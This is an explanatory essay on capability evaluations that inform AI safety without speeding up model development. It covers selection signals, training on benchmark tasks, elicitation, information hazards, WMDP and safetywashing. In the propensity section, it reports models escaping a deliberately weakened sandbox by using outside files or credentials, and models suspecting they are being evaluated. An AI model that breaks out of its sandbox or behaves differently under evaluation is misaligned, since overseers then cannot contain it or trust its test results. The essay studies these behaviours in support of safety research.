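# Designing capability evaluations that inform safety research without helping developers build stronger models

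## What the question asks and why it is hard

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies, governments and independent researchers run these tests to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or automate a large part of AI research. The results inform decisions about safeguards, but they can also help developers build stronger models sooner. The problem is to design evaluations that reveal dangerous capabilities while giving developers as little of that help as possible.

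A result from September 2026 shows both uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. It includes findings from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR gave Mythos 5.1 a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 and Opus 5. On two tasks that call for more judgement, one in open-ended research and one in conceptual reasoning, it stayed below expert level.

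A safety researcher uses this result to judge whether further safeguards are due. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which is met if a model could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second condition, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. METR considered the speedrun score consistent with an above-trend rise in some of the relevant skills. It suspected that those skills alone would not automate the work, because feedback in much real research is sparser and takes more resources to get than in a speedrun. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks, which would make the score a weaker sign of general research ability.

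Suppose a developer has two versions of a model and trained one of them heavily on tasks with a continuous score. If that version does better on the speedrun, the developer has a reason to keep the training method. The weak results on the judgement tasks suggest what to work on next. Nothing in the system card shows that Anthropic used METR's findings in this way, but a developer could do so without further information.

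The safety decision can depend on small differences. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it estimated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that an interval reaching past 2 cannot rule out a doubling. Both sides would have had less evidence to argue from if the measure had been vaguer. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

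### How an evaluation works

Evaluators begin by working out, usually with specialists, how a model could contribute to serious harm. They cannot test the harm itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for steps toward it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common approaches. An evaluator can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a skill whose absence holds attackers back, or simulate a long sequence of these steps with human participants, only some of whom have access to the model.

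For example, CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, gives a model the code, logs, messages and documents from the company's own systems as they were on a past date, and asks it to find the root cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against a rubric based on the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so the score has a stated meaning before anyone runs the test. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%.

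Elicitation is the prompting, tools, agent software or extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. It can matter more than the choice of model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common class of memory bug. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation establishes a lower bound on ability but never an upper bound, because nobody can show that the elicitation was as good as it could be. This pushes conscientious evaluators to improve their elicitation, and those who succeed also find ways to make the model more useful.

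Developers test their models long before outsiders see them. They save copies, known as checkpoints or snapshots, during training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, they may track benchmark scores during training along with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and some have begun to build dashboards to display these measures in real time. The stated purpose is to notice jumps that call for closer safety testing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also notes that it could be important to test future models for dangerous capabilities at checkpoints. But a training team can also use these dashboards to see which run is doing best. Large developers routinely repeat such measurements. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic gives each new model a recurring internal test, and that Claude's success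 rate on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

### Capability and propensity

What a system can do differs from what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes "dangerous capability evaluations" from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the now common word "propensity" for such inclinations and adds control evaluations, which test whether safety measures hold when a model tries to get round them.

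A model's capability and its inclination to misbehave can move in opposite directions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding software vulnerabilities.

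Evaluators cannot solve the design problem by measuring only propensity. A developer that trained towards better propensity scores would get a better-behaved model and not necessarily a stronger one, but the scores would not show how much damage the model could do if its good behaviour failed. Evaluators need to measure capability to estimate that. A low propensity score is also hard to interpret on its own. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside the test harder to predict.

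### Information hazards and differential progress

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which supplied the standard vocabulary for knowledge that does harm, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes the harm a misleading score can do by leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. Better measurement fixes that kind of error but can make an information hazard worse.

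Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to capability evaluations. Test items and records of a model solving them are a data hazard, because they are specific material that someone can use. News that a model has done something is an idea hazard, even without details, because showing that a thing is possible encourages others to attempt it. One example is Anthropic's report, relayed by METR, that Mythos 5.2 solves most of an internal set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of academic work. Pointing to one promising direction among many is an attention hazard, even if that direction is already in the open literature. Bostrom remarks that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A careful report on what a model still cannot do is similarly useful to people trying to improve it. Rival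 companies also face a competitiveness hazard, because one firm's information can strengthen another.

The development hazard is the type closest to the central worry. Progress in a field of knowledge leads to greater technological power, which has bad consequences whether or not anyone is competing. A developer may be sincere about safety, and may even have asked for the evaluation, but still use the result to arrive sooner at a model that nobody knows how to control. Bostrom gives a related warning about military research: a country far ahead of its rivals may gain little by inventing the next generation of weapons early, because the invention leaks and its rivals become more powerful too. Bostrom set out to catalogue such harms and did not address how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so the typology is not enough to determine whether a given evaluation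 is worth running.

The usual aim is differential progress, which means speeding up safety relative to capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive at time C and adequate safeguards at time S. The margin of safety is C − S, and a negative margin means the danger comes first. An evaluation may bring the safeguards forward by s months, because researchers learn what to prepare for, and bring the capability forward by c months, because developers learn what works. The new margin is C − S + (s − c), so the evaluation helps when s is greater than c. An evaluation can therefore be a good idea even if it accelerates capabilities, but being useful for safety research is not enough to justify it. This calculation omits the time legislators and the public need for everything else they have to do. If s and c are large and equal, they have less of that time even though the margin stays the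 same.

### Why a good warning measure ranks training methods

The difficulty is not a matter of careless evaluators. It follows from what a warning measure has to be. The argument runs as follows.

1. An evaluation gives warning of a dangerous capability only if its score tends to rise as that capability rises.
2. Training variants, the versions of a model that a developer makes with different data, methods or settings, differ in how much of the capability they have.
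3. So the variant with more of it will tend to score higher.
4. The dangerous capability tends to go together with capabilities that the developer wants.
5. The developer can see the scores and still has a choice to make with them.
6. So the scores help the developer to choose the more capable variant.

A result that helps in this way is a selection signal. Suppose model m has dangerous capability d(m) and its score is f(d(m)) plus noise, where f is increasing. If d(A) is greater than d(B), variant A has the higher expected score, so anyone who sees both scores has evidence about which variant is stronger.

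For comparisons between models, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities and continue to separate models as they improve. A developer choosing between training methods would want the same two properties. In AI research, dangerous and useful capabilities overlap almost completely, because the safety threshold covers the ability to speed up a laboratory's work, which the laboratory also wants.

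Forecasts raise the same problem more acutely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expressed hope for scaling laws that would predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its training data, algorithm and computing power, so that developers could avoid them. A developer could also use such a law to find which data and algorithm would produce the most capable model. Yet safety reviewers have good reason to want early signs. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) asked the company to report more evidence that could serve as leading indicators of AI progress.

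One weakness of the argument is its assumption that warning signs exist. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the milder "precursor" skills evaluators watch for might appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, or not at all. The evaluation would then give no warning, which is not reassuring, since nobody would want to run an evaluation like that.

Noise can be useful in a safety evaluation, because a test can be too imprecise to help developers choose between similar variants of a model and still detect a large jump in capability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic suspects the result is an artefact of the test. METR measures the longest tasks a model can handle by how long they take a human, and this measure becomes unstable above 16 hours. But The Decoder reports that METR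 believes its tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best publicly known ones. The precision a safety decision needs can be worked out formally, and it may be less than evaluators usually provide.

Evaluators can most directly attack the premise that the developer sees the result while it can still act on it. They could keep the result from the people who train the model, or produce it only after the training choices are over. Both are harder than they sound. Most leading developers keep their assessment and development teams separate, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but some have the two collaborate to monitor indicators during training. As for timing, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic later released. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay under the threshold.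 That is a guess, but a developer can also use a ranking to pick the less dangerous variant. Even when a result comes too late to affect one model, the developer can still use it when training the next.

### Three standards of success

How well an evaluation has to do depends on the standard, and people who disagree about evaluations are sometimes applying different ones.

Under the strictest standard, an evaluation must not make any developer's model more capable, or capable sooner, than it would otherwise have been. METR's published findings on Mythos 5.1 probably fail this standard, because they describe the model as especially strong where feedback is clear and plentiful, and weak in foresight, prediction and research taste. Any developer can use that description as a list of things to work on. An evaluator who insisted on this standard would have to withhold nearly every informative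 result from developers, including the developer responsible for the safeguards.

A more practical standard is that an evaluation should give a developer no marginal help, meaning nothing beyond what the developer's own tests already tell it. The same findings look much better by this standard, at least for Anthropic. The company gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, while METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR also notes that the weakness in judgement matched the impressions of an Anthropic researcher it had interviewed. A smaller developer without such resources might learn more from the published card, so anyone claiming no marginal help has to say which developer they mean. Evaluations that meet this standard can still be useful because outsiders know much less to begin with. A finding that is already known inside the company can be the first solid information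 that a regulator or an independent researcher has had.

The loosest standard, help outweighed by the benefit, allows an evaluation to accelerate capabilities if it does more for safety (s exceeds c in the notation above). Evaluations that meet either of the stricter standards also meet this one, as long as they do some good and little harm. For other evaluations, someone has to estimate both quantities. Neither can be observed directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the evaluation. Evaluators who believe in their own work will find it easy to conclude that the benefit is larger.

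## How an evaluation can help a developer build stronger models

An evaluation can speed up AI development in six ways. A developer can use the scores to choose between training variants, use the tasks as training material, read the transcripts to find the model's weaknesses, or copy the evaluators' elicitation techniques. A striking result can draw money and researchers into a field. An evaluator who has seen how one company works can also reveal to rivals what drives that company's progress.

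Most of the evidence on whether evaluations help developers build stronger models comes from ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, because there are few records of what developers did with dangerous-capability results. This evidence is easy to misread because scores on nearly every benchmark rise after its release, and most would have risen anyway as developers spent more on training. Showing that an evaluation caused progress requires comparing what happened with and without it, which hardly anyone has done.

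### Choosing between training variants

Towards the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model with different strengths. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can decide which one the company chooses. The paper studies Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses these votes to estimate a score for each model. Before a release, developers could enter several versions anonymously, see their scores, and publish only the best.

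Singh and colleagues sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they entered a few variants of their own to measure what a developer could gain.

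The gain depends on why the variants' scores differ. Suppose the variants' true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ_q points, and chance in the voting adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ_e points. If the developer picks the highest of N scores, the winner's expected score is m√(σ_q² + σ_e²) above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.0 for N = 27). The winner's expected true quality is only mσ_q²/√(σ_q² + σ_e²) above the mean. With N = 27 and both standard deviations at 10 points, the score rises by 28 points and the quality by 14. If the variants are identical, σ_q is zero, and picking the highest score raises the score but not the quality.

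Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce that gap. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, although the margins of error still overlap slightly.

Estimates differ on how much a developer could inflate its score by entering dozens of variants. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20. Arena replied that such figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as fresh votes arrive. Neither side disputes that the testing helps developers. Arena says it helps them identify their best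 models, and considers that a good thing.

Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows developers to test multiple variants, privately gives them the results once a variant has at least 1,000 votes, and shares conversations with them to help them improve their models. Developers also pay for more detailed results. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the company's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after their launch. A company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations to improve their models.

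Developers pay for signals that help them choose which model variant to release. Outsiders can't tell whether this made any particular model more capable, because they don't know which variant the developer would otherwise have released.

Singh and colleagues provide better causal evidence on the value of the site's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. As the share increased, the win rate against a similar Meta model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. But scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The data improved the model's answers to the kind of question people ask on the site, but not its general performance. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge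 instead of human voters, so even the narrow gain might not carry over to the live leaderboard.

### Using tests as practice

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. Most capability evaluations also consist of tasks with automatic graders. A developer who obtains these tasks, or learns how to make similar ones, can use them to train a model. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software.

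*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, in 12 open-source Python projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from the pull requests that resolved a reported issue, included tests, and made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a change that passes the tests. The best model at release, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

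Jimenez and colleagues wanted to guide development as well as measure it. They released their benchmark with 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects and two models trained on those examples. They did not require the training examples to include tests, so a model could learn by imitating the human fixes but generally could not have its own attempts graded.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, filled this gap with 2,438 tasks that had working software environments and tests. Training on them raised scores on two SWE-bench test sets by up to 19 percentage points. Others found ways to produce such tasks automatically. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports that one project, SWE-smith, produced more than 50,000 tasks from 128 code repositories.

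Large developers then adopted this method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of issues and pull requests. It kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked, which is SWE-bench's filter with one more check. DeepSeek trained on 24,667 coding tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports building 807,693 environments and using the technique on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. *GLM-5* (2026) and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describe similar methods for two other Chinese models.

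SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks, checked by software engineers, that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so the benchmark had a safety use. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning it. First, reviewers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not solve reliably and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Second, every frontier model the company probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version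 that introduced it.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on a coding benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

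The scores are not enough to establish that the benchmark drove progress, because memorised answers raise a score without making a model a better programmer. The timing also gives reason to doubt it. According to *SWE-Bench+* (2024), the best score on the full benchmark had reached about 22% within a year, before SWE-Gym offered the first practice environment of this kind.

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of practice. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 new tasks, 1,000 in the format of SWE-bench and 700 in the format of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. They checked that none of the tasks overlapped with the six benchmarks they used for testing. The model improved on all six. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from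 67.4% to 82.0% on a version of Terminal-Bench. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems that take hours to build, the number of tasks it completed rose from 1 to 5 out of 20, although none of the 1,700 training tasks were that large.

The three researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies such tasks, and they ran each benchmark only once. Still, four of the benchmarks came out after the training data was collected, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Practice on tasks in a benchmark's format can make a model better at coding in general. How much SWE-bench itself contributed is less certain, because software projects already had issues, fixes and tests, and somebody would probably have turned them into practice tasks anyway. The benchmark may have brought that forward by months or by years, but nobody has measured which.

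Some features that make a test good at giving warning also make it useful for training. In Mehta and colleagues' method, the model attempts each task eight times and learns from differences between the attempts. It learns nothing if all eight fail or all eight succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of this is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.05. Partial credit largely solves this problem because failed attempts can still earn different scores. The researchers therefore rewarded each attempt for the fraction of requested checks it passed, but gave no reward if it broke existing functions.

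In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, invited proposals for benchmarks that would show whether AI agents were about to have very large effects, including catastrophic ones. It too preferred partial credit, along with tasks ranging from easy to very hard, because it wanted scores to rise steadily and not jump without warning. Builders of training environments want much the same range of difficulty. The organisation's money has also reached training research directly. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which describes a practice environment that raised an open model's score to 51% on SWE-bench Verified, acknowledges one of its grants.

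### What developers pay for practice tasks

Developers now buy these tasks in bulk. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few very complex ones cost as much as $20,000. At the usual prices, a set of 1,700 would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. A detailed practice copy, for agents, of a commercial product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

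Total spending on training environments is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures could be right if the $1 billion was an ambition. For comparison, Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. The Next Web reported that two suppliers of training data, Mercor and Handshake, had each reached roughly $1 billion in annualised revenue by spring 2026, but that includes other work, such as human labelling.

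At these prices, the items in a leaked test are probably often worth little to a large developer, which could replace 500 leaked coding tasks for $1 million or less. The idea behind a test may be worth more, because a developer can use it to commission thousands of similar tasks. Items can also cost more to replace in fields where few people can write them, which is one reason OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, caused a dispute.

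A published test idea can quickly reach the market for environments. Barber and Denain found that Prime Intellect, which pays outsiders to build environments, had requested some based on prominent benchmarks and others based on nanoGPT speedrunning, the kind of task METR gave Mythos 5.1.

### Finding weaknesses

Evaluators read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to check whether a failure reflects a real limit or a fault in the test. A developer can read the same records to find out what to fix in the model.

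Mehta and colleagues show how specific such a diagnosis can be. DeepSWE tasks require adding new features to existing software. Before training, their model's failures on these tasks were mostly near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the transcripts they read, the model dropped a requirement, tested only cases its code already handled, broke something that had worked, or checked its result against an assumption it had not verified. Anyone ordering new training tasks could use this list of errors as a specification. But the researchers did this analysis after training, so it cannot have caused the improvement they measured.

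*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that at least a fifth of the cases in its search tests exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. DeepSeek then changed how the agent managed its history, and the score on BrowseComp, a test of web searching, rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. Running the benchmark exposed the fault, and fixing it improved the agent, at least on that test. DeepSeek did the analysis itself, but an outside evaluator who shared the same analysis would have saved it that work, and a small developer might not have found the fault on its own.

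Outsiders do give developers such material. For example, Arena shares conversations with developers before a release, and the developers can use them for this kind of analysis. There is no public record of what the companies changed after reading them.

### Borrowing the evaluator's methods

Good elicitation can greatly raise a model's score without further training, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on memory bugs. A developer could build the same elicitation techniques into its products.

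Epoch AI's experience suggests that the effect remains large. In February 2026 it upgraded the agent software, test environments and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly. The models had not changed, so this is clear evidence that elicitation raises scores, but it is weak evidence that products benefit, because Epoch AI was learning from the developers. It modelled several of its tools on ones that Anthropic and OpenAI already offered, and it also runs the benchmark with the companies' own coding agents.

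In at least one case the reverse happened, and a design from evaluation became part of a training method. Jimenez, *SWE-bench*'s lead author, also helped write mini-swe-agent, a very simple program that lets a model work through a command line. Mehta and colleagues trained their model in a loop of the same style. A minimal loop is easy to write, though, so they could have managed without the earlier design.

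Better agent software may also matter less as models improve. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives scores between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified across several agent programs, so a clever design can add little on that benchmark.

Open Philanthropy tried to limit this route through its grant rules. It refused proposals whose main aim was a better agent, but accepted that projects might improve agents incidentally while establishing baseline scores. This exception is hard to avoid, because a benchmark whose only baseline is a badly built agent would make models look safer than they are. Open Philanthropy also recognised the argument that the benchmarks themselves could accelerate dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater and gave out $25 million.

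### Attracting attention and money

An evaluation can spur development even if only its headline result gets out. If the result shows that models can do profitable work, investors have a reason to fund further development, and rival companies learn that they are behind. This combines the attention hazard and the idea hazard in Bostrom's list with a financial incentive.

Companies care about the publicity. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained it the next day. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies were testing several variants at once. It also suggests that the companies valued first place highly.

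There is much less evidence that an evaluation brought money into AI development. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, but that was an investment in testing models, not building them. Nobody seems to have traced an investment in a developer to a particular evaluation result.

The effect on research effort is more plausible. A founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories concentrate heavily on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. If so, a good measure of a previously vague skill could lead developers to work on it sooner. The many training sets modelled on SWE-bench are consistent with this. But developers would have worked on coding anyway because they could sell it, so the benchmark may not have caused the rise in effort and scores that followed its release.

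### Revealing what drives a company's progress

To judge how fast a company is progressing and whether that progress will continue, an evaluator needs to know what it depends on, which might be more computing power, a new source of data or a change in training method. The company's rivals may not know this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in a METR report of November 2026 on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

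*DeepSeek-V3.2* contains a public example of this kind of knowledge. DeepSeek saw consistent improvement as it spent more on reinforcement learning, and its budget for this had passed 10% of the cost of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A rival could use that figure when deciding how to divide its own computing budget. DeepSeek chose to publish the figure, but an evaluator with inside access could release a similar fact that a company had kept secret.

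Nobody has shown that a rival changed its plans after such a disclosure, and it would be hard to show because companies do not explain these decisions publicly. Their behaviour does suggest that they value the information. Barber and Denain found that some developers build training environments themselves partly to keep their priorities confidential, and that an exclusive contract with a supplier costs four or five times as much as a shared one. But a company would guard a commercial advantage even if losing it would not speed up the field as a whole, so this secrecy is weak evidence of how much disclosure would accelerate progress.

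For each route, the table gives the information that has to reach a developer and the companies that stand to gain from it.

| Route | What must leak | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection signal | Scores for two or more variants, while the developer can still choose between them | The tested developer |
| Training signal | The tasks and their graders, or a description good enough to make similar ones | Both, if published; otherwise whoever obtains them |
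| Diagnosis of weaknesses | Transcripts or a detailed analysis of failures | Mainly the tested developer; also rivals whose models fail in the same way, if published |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, agent software and settings | Both, if published; otherwise the tested developer |
| Attention and investment | The headline result | Both |
| Knowledge of what drives progress | The link between a company's methods or spending and its results | Rivals |

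## Choosing what to measure

Evaluators can try to choose tests where dangerous abilities overlap less with the abilities developers want. Four subjects look promising: abilities with little market value, safety properties that do not rise with general ability, what people can achieve with a model's help, and changes in how a company does its research. Developers may have less use for these results, but safety researchers may also learn less from them.

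### Abilities with little market value

Very few customers want to make a biological weapon, so a developer has little commercial reason to train a model for it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of knowledge in this area, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

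A public test of weapons knowledge could teach an attacker. When Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark, they therefore sorted knowledge into three levels: harmless general biology, expert material such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and plainly dangerous information such as instructions for making smallpox. WMDP's questions come from the middle level and serve as proxies, so a model's score on them should indicate how much it knows at the dangerous level.

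The question writers found proxies in three ways. In biology they used precursors. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible comes before developing new ones. In chemistry they used neighbours, which are questions close to the boundary of what is sensitive. In cybersecurity they used components. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover just one of these.

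Li and colleagues left out of WMDP every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The questions about releasing pathogens cover only historical weapons and attacks. Some areas of biology are missing because naming them in public seemed too risky. The test also covers little defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because Li and colleagues wanted developers to use it to remove knowledge from models without removing defensive knowledge.

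The proxies were checked in a private test. Two open models answered 122 biology questions that had been removed as too sensitive, and both scored about as well on these as on the public questions. This supports using the proxies, but the test covered only two models, and neither was among the strongest even in 2024.

Researchers can use WMDP to test unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, without making models stronger. Li and colleagues' method cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP this way, on Zephyr-7B and a smaller model.

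WMDP is less useful as a warning about the strongest models. Li and colleagues expected a low score to be reassuring, but noted that a model with a high score might still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. High scores are now normal on tests of this kind. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Once models beat experts, a knowledge test can no longer rule out danger, and it gives little idea of how much there is.

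The assumption of low market value is also less reliable than it seems. The safer an evaluator makes the questions, the closer they come to ordinary biology, which developers do want. WMDP, for example, includes questions about viral vectors, which are also important in gene therapy. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general-purpose agents that can increasingly do some biological design work on their own and have many legitimate uses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a British laboratory that will work on medicines as well as biosecurity. Only a small part of biology is of interest solely to attackers, and evaluators cannot safely publish questions about that part.

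### Measuring with a narrow sample

A test might measure an ability while covering too little of the field to be useful for training. Suppose a field consists of K separate facts, a model knows a share p of them, and an evaluator asks about n facts chosen at random. The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which does not depend on K as long as the field is much larger than the test. With 500 questions and p = 0.5, the score is accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points, 95% of the time. If the field has 100,000 facts, a developer that trained on all 500 answers would cover 0.5% of them.

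This works only if the facts are separate. Skills such as coding are not separate, since practice on one set of coding tasks made Mehta and colleagues' model better at others. Even factual knowledge may be more connected than the calculation assumes. Li and colleagues' unlearning method never used the WMDP questions, only keywords and papers on related topics, yet it also removed much of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology. This evidence is indirect, because unlearning is not simply learning in reverse and the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain from a few hundred biology questions, which is what the claim is about.

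A small set of questions spread across a field measures it well and gives away few answers, but even a large set can miss what matters if it comes from one part of the field. Li and colleagues criticised private evaluations for this narrow coverage, because a model that fails on the few routes to harm tested may still be dangerous by another. Spreading the questions out avoids this problem, but it also shows developers which topics to cover when commissioning training material.

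A narrow sample can at most protect against developers training on the test, but they can still use an accurate score to choose between models.

### Safety properties that do not rise with general ability

An evaluator could instead look for a safety property that is unrelated to how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were worried that developers could present ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, describes a three-step method for checking whether a safety property is unrelated to capability.

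1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics, and put each benchmark on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's value on it is its capability score.
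3. They arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. This compares rankings: 1 means that both put the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results, which are for models from 2024 and earlier.

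| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
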